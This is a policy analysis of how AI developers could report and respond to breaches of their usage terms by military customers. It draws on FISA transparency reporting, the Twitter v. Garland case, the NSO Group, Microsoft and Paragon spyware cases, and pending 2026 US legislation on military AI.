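A cleared reviewer can report only to the few people entitled to hear the findings. Voters and most of the developer's employees would learn nothing about breaches unless someone published totals. American technology companies already publish totals for another closely guarded subject, the government's demands for user data in national security investigations.

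### Reporting secret demands in bands

The FBI can demand basic records about a user with a national security letter, and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) can also cover the content of messages. Companies that receive either generally have to keep it secret. Until 2014 the government classified even the total numbers of letters and orders. It relaxed this policy after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents about American surveillance, according to *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress and VanDyke, 2023). Congress then wrote a somewhat broader version of the relaxed policy into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015.

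The act's reporting rules, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, let a company choose one of four formats.

| Width of each band | How often | What the company may count | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Twice a year | Letters, orders for content and orders for other data, with some detail on legal authority | 180 days for FISA orders |
| 500 | Twice a year | The same three categories, with less detail | 180 days for FISA orders |
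| 250 | Twice a year | One combined total | None |
| 100 | Once a year | One combined total | One year |

A company that wants narrower bands has to give up detail, and for the narrowest bands it also has to wait a year before publishing. If it receives its first FISA order for a new service, it must leave that order out of the two more detailed reports for 540 days, presumably because reporting it would reveal that the government had started collecting data from that service. The company and the government can also agree on a different format.

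The lowest band in all four formats includes zero. Anthropic reported 0–99 demands for 2024 and OpenAI reported 0–249 for the second half of 2025, so either company may have received none.

Bands conceal much less about large numbers. Microsoft reported that FISA orders for content affected 24,000–24,999 accounts in the first half of 2023, up from 20,500–20,999 in the previous six months. Readers can calculate from these ranges that the number grew by 14 to 22 percent.

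Readers also can't check the figures. Microsoft (2017) corrected a report that had put the number of FISA orders for content at 1,000–1,499, when the right band was 0–499.

### Why a court stopped Twitter from publishing more

In April 2014 Twitter sent the FBI a draft report on the demands it had received in the second half of 2013. It wanted to publish exact numbers, including any zeros, as well as ranges as narrow as 25, starting at one. The FBI refused, but was willing to let Twitter say that the demands affected only a tiny percentage of its users. Twitter sued that October and lost in the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit in March 2023.

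Jay Tabb, an FBI official, gave the court several reasons for secrecy. He said a rise or fall in the numbers would show whether investigators were paying more or less attention to Twitter. Separate counts for each type of demand would show what kind of data they were collecting, and a terrorist could infer from a zero that the platform was safe to use. If Twitter published such figures, other companies would probably follow, and a foreign intelligence service could combine their reports.

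The court applied strict scrutiny, its usual test for limits on what people may say about a subject, and still ruled for the government, relying mainly on classified evidence. One of Twitter's lawyers had passed a background check to see that evidence, but the government decided the lawyer had no need to know it. The EFF, a digital rights group, called the ruling a new low in judicial deference to secrecy. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Twitter v. Garland* (2023).

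It is troubling that Twitter could not answer the evidence that decided its case. But Judge Lawrence VanDyke, who agreed with the result, thought the public evidence was enough. Tabb's point about zeros is also persuasive without any secret details.

A developer that sued to publish figures on military use would probably do no better than Twitter did. Twitter knew about the demands only because the government had sent them in confidence, and a developer would similarly learn of breaches on a classified network only because the military or its contractor had reported them. A developer would be much safer agreeing on the format of the figures in the contract before deployment.

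But Tabb's reasons apply more strongly to some of the figures a developer might publish than to others. An enemy can learn which service to use from a report of zero surveillance orders, but would learn almost nothing about how to fight from a report of zero confirmed breaches of a usage policy.

### An annual report for the hypothetical case

In the made-up case, three commands send 12 million prompts a year, and 120 of them break the developer's terms. The integrator notices 24 of these, and an inspector general confirms nine. The developer asks for two audits, and the Pentagon refuses one. One subcontractor loses its access after a breach.

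Software inside the classified network could produce most of the totals without releasing any prompts. The table shows what the developer might publish a year later.

| Figure | True value | Published | What a reader learns | What an adversary could infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands using the model | 3 | 1–9 | Whether use is narrow or widespread | How much the armed forces depend on it |
| Networks | 1 | 1–9 | Roughly how many systems need checking | With an exact figure, that one attack could cut off every command |
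| Share of prompts by task | Logistics 80%, intelligence 18%, targeting 2% | Logistics over 50%, intelligence 10–29%, targeting 0–9% | What the military mostly uses the model for | With recent figures, that it is preparing an attack |
| Audits requested | 2 | 2 | Whether the developer is trying to check | Almost nothing |
| Audits refused | 1 | 1 | Whether the customer allows checks | With a date, that something sensitive was under way |
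| Suspected breaches | 24 | 10–49 | How often the checks raise an alarm | Roughly how closely anyone watches the users |
| Confirmed breaches | 9 | 5–9 | Whether anyone found the limits broken | Little, unless a jump coincides with a known operation |
| Suspensions | 1 | 1–4 | Whether breaches have consequences | With recent figures, that a unit has lost a tool |

If the report used the narrowest band in the 2015 act, every count in the table would appear as 0–99. A band of 0–9 would be better but would still not distinguish nine confirmed breaches from none, so a developer could accurately publish "0–9" for years while its customer broke the terms every month or two. The report should therefore list zero separately for breaches and suspensions, as Twitter wanted to do for surveillance orders. The band for targeting can still include zero, because an enemy might benefit from learning that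 the model plays no part in choosing targets.

Bands also hide less when a number changes slowly. If the developer reports 1–9 commands for several years and then 10–19, a reader can guess that the true number has just reached ten. Delaying publication reduces the harm, and the developer could delay the first report on a new network for longer, as happens for new services under the 2015 act.

Even an exact count of confirmed breaches is a poor guide to how many took place. In this case the inspector confirmed nine of 120 breaches. A better classifier might raise the confirmed count to 40 the next year while the commands' behavior improved, so a developer that improved its detection would appear to have a worse customer. A command could also keep the count at zero by never finishing its investigations. Publishing suspected breaches next to confirmed ones would make that easier to spot, because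 24 suspected breaches with none confirmed would look odd.

The report should also include the number of records checked and how they were chosen. Suppose an auditor reads 120,000 prompts, picked at random from the year's 12 million, and finds no breach. With 95 percent confidence, the true share of breaches is below about 3 divided by the sample size, or 1 in 40,000, which allows for as many as 300 breaches in the year. A reader who saw only "no breaches found" might reasonably assume there were hardly any.

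Congress and the public do not need the same version of a report on military AI use. The U.S. Code already requires the FBI director to give congressional committees a quarterly count of certain searches for information about Americans. A military AI report could similarly give the committees exact figures and everyone else ranges.

### What developers publish now

Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, and reversing 42,000 bans in a period when users filed 398,000 appeals. It publishes no equivalent figures for military customers.

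OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 620 for other information, such as account details, in the first half of 2026. Microsoft publishes counts of legal demands for data belonging to its business and public-sector customers, and Google publishes counts of government requests for user data. These figures all cover governments seeking information about others. None of these companies appears to publish regular figures on how armed forces use its models.

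OpenAI has come closest to a general policy on overseeing such uses. In July 2026, it published principles for national security work, in which it accepts that its own visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. It calls for government officials to be able to oversee high-risk uses, with help from audit logs or misuse classifiers where the risk warrants it. OpenAI plans to share lessons from individual cases within the company, as far as secrecy allows, but has not committed in the principles to publishing any counts.

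The following month, OpenAI offered official oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). It also plans to test tools that help reviewers examine the records behind decisions made with AI. Only authorized government officials will have access to the findings. That is a sensible way to protect secrets, and an inspector general with better tools might find breaches that no public report would reveal. But the public would have to trust the inspector general to act on them.

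### What NSO Group's totals leave out

The Israeli company NSO Group sells governments Pegasus, spyware that extracts data from phones. It is in a similar position to a developer whose model runs on a classified network, because it does not operate Pegasus for its customers and cannot see in real time whom they target. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) adds that many customers will not or legally cannot tell a private company about their work.

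NSO still published totals. From January 2021 to the end of 2023, it received 39 outside reports of possible misuse, opened 19 investigations and stopped working with six customers. It said reports had fallen significantly and credited its compliance program. Reports could also have fallen because victims and journalists discovered less misuse, and readers can't tell from the totals which explanation is right. NSO did not name the six customers, so outsiders could not check whether it had cut them off.

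NSO's contracts require customers to tell the company immediately if they learn of possible misuse. Yet most allegations came from outsiders such as journalists and human rights groups. According to The Jerusalem Post, outside reports prompted 11 of the company's 12 inquiries into misuse in 2020. Customers apparently reported very little of their own misconduct, which suggests that a public count relying on military customers to report themselves could miss many cases.

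A developer could expect even less help from outsiders. Investigators can find traces of Pegasus on a victim's phone, as Amnesty International did for two Serbian journalists in February 2025. But someone whose name an analyst has run through a language model would probably never find out, and would have no device for investigators to examine.

A company that publishes figures voluntarily can stop doing so. NSO's January 2026 report no longer gave the number of customers the company had refused or dropped, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*. The report also omitted NSO's total number of customers. A contract for military AI should therefore list the figures to be published and when they are due, so that neither the developer nor its customer can quietly drop an embarrassing figure.

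### Who has the figures

A developer cannot publish figures it does not receive. Anthropic could not see the prompts or risk scores from Claude Gov, so it could not have filled in most of the table. A developer in that position should say that it gets no information about breaches, because "we know of no breaches" would be true but misleading.

A developer could still count its own requests. The one in the made-up case knows from its records that it asked for two audits and got one. It also knows how many integrators it supplies and how many quarterly reports arrived late or never came. Publishing these figures would reveal few secrets, and the public could learn a lot from a long run of refusals. But publishing them could anger the customer, since the Pentagon listed Anthropic's use of publicity among its reasons for calling the company a threat.

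An integrator may see more of the military use than a developer does, especially if it supplies several developers' models to the same commands. It could publish one total for all the models, which would reveal less about any single model but would hide which one people had misused. However, it would have its usual conflict of interest and might not hold the logs.

The government has the best access and can decide what to declassify, but it would be reporting on itself. It already publishes some figures on secret work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has issued a report on the use of surveillance powers every year since 2014, including the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding National Security Authorities Calendar Year 2025*. The Pentagon also seems willing to publicize how many people use AI. Its GenAI.mil platform had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026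 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), but that figure doesn't show whether anyone has misused it. More detail has so far tended to come out through lawsuits.

Civilian agencies have to publish much more. They list their uses of AI in an annual inventory, and the 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* explains that the inventory leaves out the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and secret national security uses elsewhere in government. The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies report many ordinary commercial products only in consolidated form.

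Even these public counts are hard to interpret. Government Executive calculated that the number of uses had grown by 105 percent in a year, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put the growth at nearly 70 percent. The figures differ because the two outlets used different totals for 2024. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it changed what it reported. The FBI listed 50 uses in January 2026, but its chief AI officer later said the bureau had approved 139, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026).

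The inventories can still expose failures. The FBI's January entries covered nine uses already running that the government considers "high-impact", and the bureau had not completed the required risk management for any of them. A similar Pentagon inventory could leave out sensitive uses and still show whether the rest had passed their checks.

Congress could narrow the Pentagon's exemption by requiring banded totals like those in the table and having the inspector general compare them with the logs. It could also require the Pentagon and the developer to each publish how many breach notices passed between them. If the Pentagon reported sending nine notices and the developer reported receiving four, Congress would know, without seeing any prompts, that something had gone wrong.

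## Responding to a suspected breach

A quarterly report, an auditor's finding or a newspaper article may lead a developer to suspect that a military customer has broken the developer's terms. The developer then has to act on incomplete evidence, and the customer can shut it out of government work. No developer appears to have published a procedure for this, so the six steps below are only a suggestion. The developer should stop at the first step that produces a satisfactory answer.

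### Six steps

In the made-up case, suppose a newspaper reports that the second command searched government-purchased location data to identify Americans who attended a protest. The article cites two unnamed officials and mentions AI, but doesn't identify which company made it. The developer's terms ban mass surveillance of Americans.

The developer should begin by preserving the evidence. It can keep its own emails, support records and usage reports, and ask the integrator not to delete logs from that period. The main danger is that routine deletion removes the logs before anyone agrees on who may read them. A request that names the command and the dates could warn whoever ran the search, so it is safer to ask the integrator to keep the logs of all three commands for the whole quarter. If the article is wrong, the developer has accused nobody and the integrator has only stored some extra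 logs.

Next, the developer asks the integrator questions that don't require it to describe an operation, such as whether the second command had access to this model on those dates and whether the integrator's software connected the model to location data. The answers may resolve the suspicion, since the command may have used a competitor's model. But the integrator may not know, may not be allowed to answer, or may pass the question on as a complaint, as Palantir reportedly did after the Maduro raid. The developer should ask in writing and make clear that it is not objecting to anything. If the suspicion is mistaken, the main harm at this stage is lost goodwill, though an annoyed integrator could start recommending another company's model.

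If the integrator can't settle the question, the developer asks the government. The contract should name an official to answer these questions, perhaps a Pentagon lawyer, and set a deadline for the reply. The official could choose from a few agreed answers: the use did not happen, it happened and the terms allowed it, it happened and the command has stopped, or the answer can be given only to a cleared reviewer. Without agreed answers, the official may reply that everything was lawful, which does not settle whether the command broke the terms. The official may also repeat what the command told them. A wrong accusation does the developer much more harm at this stage, because the Pentagon decides whether to renew the contract and has already held one question against Anthropic.

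Next, cleared reviewers can read the logs, find out where the data came from and look for a court order. The Pentagon could stall by disputing their need to know, so the contract should set a time limit for the review. A review takes officers away from their work and may put an innocent analyst under suspicion, so the developer needs reasonable evidence before asking for one. An article with two sources might be enough, but a single classifier alert would not be, since fewer than one in a hundred flagged prompts was a real breach in the earlier example.

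If the reviewers find a breach that the command won't stop, or the Pentagon refuses any review, the developer can try to suspend part of the service. Suspension disrupts legitimate work whether or not the breach is real. If the disruption would do harm *D*, and letting a real breach continue would do harm *B*, suspension is worthwhile only when the probability of a breach is greater than *D*/*B*. If cutting off the second command entirely would do 90 percent as much harm as the surveillance, the developer would need to be more than 90 percent sure of the breach. If it could block only bulk searches of personal data, the disruption might do 20 percent as much harm, and much weaker evidence would justify it. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but a narrow suspension is easier to defend because it disrupts less legitimate work. In combat, *D* could exceed *B*, and then no amount of evidence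 would justify suspension.

On a classified network, only the integrator or the military may be able to carry out a suspension. The Pentagon would also probably see a right to suspend as a veto over its operations, so the contract could require notice and exempt anything that protects forces under attack. A developer that can't negotiate even this limited right could still decline to supply the next version of the model.

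Termination is the last resort. It would also affect the first and third commands, which did nothing wrong, and would cut off whatever information the developer was receiving. If the accusation was false, the developer probably couldn't win the contract back by apologizing. It could lose the revenue, face a claim from the integrator and become known as a supplier that abandons forces in the field.

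### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft investigated the Israeli military's use of its technology twice in 2025 and reached different conclusions. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence of a breach after interviewing dozens of employees, studying documents and hiring an outside firm. It acknowledged it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines. It also could not see into the Israeli defense ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied.

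The second inquiry followed the Guardian's August 6 report on an intelligence unit's recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it, with technical help from a consultancy. On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence for parts of the report. The evidence included records of how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and of its use of AI services.

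The storage figures were useful because they could support or undermine a specific claim by the Guardian, even though they do not show what a file contains. The first review, by contrast, had looked more broadly at whether Microsoft's technology had harmed people. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

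Microsoft told the ministry about its findings several days before announcing its decision, according to Guardian reporting excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It then disabled specific subscriptions, including storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Its review was still under way, and 50 days had passed since the article appeared. That is fast for a corporate investigation, but it gave the unit plenty of time to move its files.

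### Paragon and Italy

Paragon Solutions, a company founded in Israel and now owned by American investors, sells governments a program called Graphite that breaks into phones. In early 2025 WhatsApp revealed that someone had used it to target 90 people, including Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage. Both of Italy's intelligence agencies were Paragon customers.

Paragon and the Italian government disagree about how their relationship ended. In June 2025, Paragon said it had offered the government and parliament a way to check whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and had canceled its contracts when they declined (LaPresse, 2025). The Italian parliament's intelligence committee confirmed in its report that the agencies had not taken up Paragon's proposal to check their system logs (Il Sole 24 Ore, *Paragon, contract with Italy terminated over cancelled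 case*). But unnamed Italian sources said the two sides had ended the contract by mutual agreement, and that Italy had refused the check to protect confidential information (*Paragon says it canceled contracts with Italy over government’s refusal to investigate*).

An anonymous source had earlier given the Guardian a slightly different account, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In it, Paragon suspended the contract as a precaution when the first allegation emerged, then terminated it after deciding that Italy had broken the terms. Paragon may have treated Italy's refusal as the breach, or may have had other evidence that it never published. Both sides had a motive to shape the story, since Paragon markets itself as an ethical spyware company and Italy denied any involvement in the hacking. But they agree that Paragon offered to check the logs and Italy refused.

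The parliamentary committee found no evidence that the two agencies had targeted Cancellato. In March 2026, Italian prosecutors confirmed that someone had hacked his phone, according to Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026). Their confirmation does not establish who did it, but it shows that Paragon had good reason to ask and that public investigators with legal powers could confirm something the vendor could not.

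The table compares the two companies with a developer in Anthropic's position, whose model runs on a classified network that others control.

| | Microsoft | Paragon | Developer of a classified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What started the inquiry | A newspaper investigation | WhatsApp's discovery of the attacks | Probably a leak or a press report |
| Evidence the vendor had | Storage and service records, emails, financial statements | Unclear, but it wanted to check logs on Italy's systems | Contract records and whatever the integrator reports |
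| What it could not see | The stored files, and anything on other clouds | The agencies' logs | Prompts, outputs and risk scores |
| What it could switch off | Particular subscriptions | It suspended and then ended the contract, though Italy calls the ending mutual | New versions and support, but not the running copy |

In both cases, outsiders reported the suspected breach. Microsoft could act without the customer's cooperation because it ran the service and held the billing records. Paragon needed the customer's permission to look at the logs. Without it, Paragon could either keep supplying the customer without knowing whether a breach had occurred or end the contract.

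A developer could write Paragon's approach into its contract with a clause that lets it leave if the customer refuses a check, without having to prove a breach. But a military has legitimate reasons to keep a vendor out of its logs, so a refusal is weak evidence of misconduct. Under a fairer clause, a refusal would automatically send the question to a cleared reviewer, and the developer would gain the right to leave only if the customer blocked the reviewer too.

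### Why legal remedies come late

A developer with an ordinary federal contract could sue instead, but the government has powers that most customers lack. As Tillipman explains, it can end the contract for its own convenience and direct changes to the work. A contractor that disagrees usually has to keep performing while it pursues a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, and it can usually win only money. In the protest example, the command could go on searching while the developer's lawyers prepared their claim.

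The developer's damages are also hard to calculate. The search harmed the people in the data, who are not parties to the contract, and cost the developer little or nothing. The contract could set a fixed payment for each proven breach, but the Pentagon would have little reason to agree to one.

An other transaction agreement could provide a faster way to resolve disputes, such as a decision by a named senior official within ten days. But if the agreement does not cover disputes, the developer may have no clear way to pursue one.

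A developer that supplies its model through an integrator would normally sue the integrator. A court might order the integrator to stop supplying the second command, but a judge would probably hesitate to do this during a war, given how reluctant the D.C. Circuit was in April to interfere with the Pentagon's access to AI. The developer would also have to prove the breach with classified logs that it may not be allowed to see, let alone show to a court.

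Tillipman points out that even a strong right to terminate does not stop a forbidden use while the contract is in force, and that by the time the company withdraws its technology, the use has already happened.

### When forces depend on the model

Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets for the US campaign in Iran through Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Post, commanders had become so dependent on Claude that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. The military reportedly continued using Claude in Iran after Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to national security.

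The pace of the campaign helps explain this dependence. The United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). A headquarters that plans strikes at that speed cannot easily go back to doing the work by hand. Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute, said planners now also have AI work out which weapons to use and how to combine them into a plan (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*).

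One power the government could use is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February. Castro (2026) argued in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* that the government should not use a law meant for mobilizing industry in emergencies to force a company to accept contract terms it has rejected. The government's authority under the act to make a developer retrain a model to remove its refusals is also less clear than its authority to make the developer deliver an existing product.

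The government might not need the act, since the military can physically keep using a copy that the developer can't switch off. The developer could argue that this was unlawful, but its only practical leverage would be to withhold support and new versions.

However, the Pentagon may be becoming less dependent on any one developer. In a sworn declaration from June 2026, its chief AI officer said that a government version of Grok, xAI's model, had contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the Iran war. "Contributed" could cover anything from choosing targets to formatting reports, but Claude was evidently not the only model in use. In May the Pentagon also announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to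 expand its oversight*).

If the military had more suppliers, a developer could withdraw without endangering troops, but another model could then take over the task it had forbidden. Altman told OpenAI's staff in March that he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted. If so, withdrawing may keep a developer from taking part in a misuse without stopping the misuse.

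### Leaving the decision to public bodies

One of the main arguments for sending concerns to public bodies is that a company's refusal cannot constrain a government that can buy AI elsewhere. Rozenshtein (2026) made this argument in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, adding that only legislation survives a change of supplier or president. He thought Anthropic's limits were reasonable but asked readers to imagine a future administration whose AI supplier refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement.

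Castro also wanted Congress to set the boundaries, though he saw more value in safeguards built by companies. He compared them to the safety standards that aerospace contractors impose. He warned that if the Pentagon insisted on removing the safeguards, some developers would leave the market and others would weaken theirs to keep their contracts.

Inspectors general, Congress and the courts could each examine the protest search, but none would fully substitute for the developer's own decision.

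The Pentagon's inspector general is probably the best at establishing the facts. But the office can only recommend changes, and the president can dismiss the inspector general. The office also has little reason to enforce a private company's terms, so it might close the case if the search was legal but broke the usage policy.

Congressional committees can question officials in public, change the law and withhold money. How they receive a complaint may depend on which party controls them. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take over the committees on January 3, 2027. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Adam Smith, who is in line to lead the House Armed Services Committee, said its Democrats would make oversight of the Pentagon and the administration their top priority, including contracts with private companies. A developer should send the same material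 to the senior members of both parties, because taking its concerns only to the president's opponents would look partisan.

A court can issue a binding decision, but only if someone with a legal claim sues, and people can't sue if they don't know that a command searched for them. Courts are also slow. Anthropic waited more than five months for rulings on its two designations. In a July report on the dispute, the Congressional Research Service listed waiting for the courts as one of Congress's options, along with more oversight and new legislation (MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*).

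If the search may have been illegal, it seems best for the developer to report it to an inspector general and the committees, which can investigate and have public authority to judge the government. If the search was legal but broke the developer's terms, these bodies may not help, and the developer has to decide for itself whether to keep supplying the model. Rozenshtein's view allows this, because he thinks a company may refuse work it objects to as long as it accepts losing the business.

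### Bills and defense authorization provisions

Several proposals from 2026 would create records that an investigator could use. The most relevant to the protest search is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June. The bill classes certain uses as "high-consequence", including support for lethal targeting and some analysis of people in the United States. Before the Pentagon could deploy AI for these uses, a very senior official would have to confirm in writing that it met several requirements, including logs good enough to support an investigation. The Pentagon would also have to notify the Armed Services committees 15 days before it first deployed AI for each category of use, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

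Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* covers weapon systems that use AI to recommend or engage targets. The Pentagon would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, along with what the operators did, in enough detail to review compliance afterwards. It would also have to identify a commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. These records could show whether a person really approved a strike, which a developer can't tell from a prompt. The bill would also protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo.

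Another bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would send information the other way. Introduced in September by Senators Jim Banks and Gillibrand, it would require companies with large Pentagon AI contracts to report acute national security risks within 72 hours, and the Pentagon to tell the Armed Services committees within seven days. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) explains that the bill would also cover companies that build on another developer's model, so it could reach integrators. The bill addresses threats such as stolen models and sabotage, not how a military command uses a working model.

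The annual defense authorization bill has the best chance of becoming law. The Senate committee's version would require the military to record how AI-enabled systems select targets and to set up a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also ban certain kinds of domestic surveillance with AI, using AI to launch nuclear weapons, and lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed the same three bans in her AI Guardrails Act, but the committee dropped her waiver for autonomous weapons, according to Just Security. The House version would create a Pentagon program to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

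| Measure | Who would receive the information | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate defense authorization bill | The Pentagon | Approved in committee in June, but the full Senate has not debated it |
| House defense authorization bill | The Pentagon | Passed the House on July 22 |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | The Pentagon, with notices to the Armed Services committees | Referred to committee in June |
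| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | The Pentagon's cleared staff | Referred to committee in June |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | The Pentagon, then the Armed Services committees | Referred to committee in September |

These measures would mainly help public investigators, since they require reports to the Pentagon or Congress and not to developers. A repository of failures could also miss the protest search entirely, because nothing malfunctioned if the model correctly identified everyone who attended. Just Security similarly criticizes the Senate proposals because most focus on technical failures and few specifically require reports of harm to civilians.

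Negotiators from the two chambers are working on a compromise defense bill. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a government funding package that might include the defense bill (Richman 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Thune hoped to release the text that weekend, so it is not yet clear which AI provisions have survived. If Congress does not finish by January 3, all of these bills expire and the new Democratic majorities will start again. Jack Reed, whose proposal with Chris Coons supplied much of the Senate committee's language on military AI, is in line to chair that committee.
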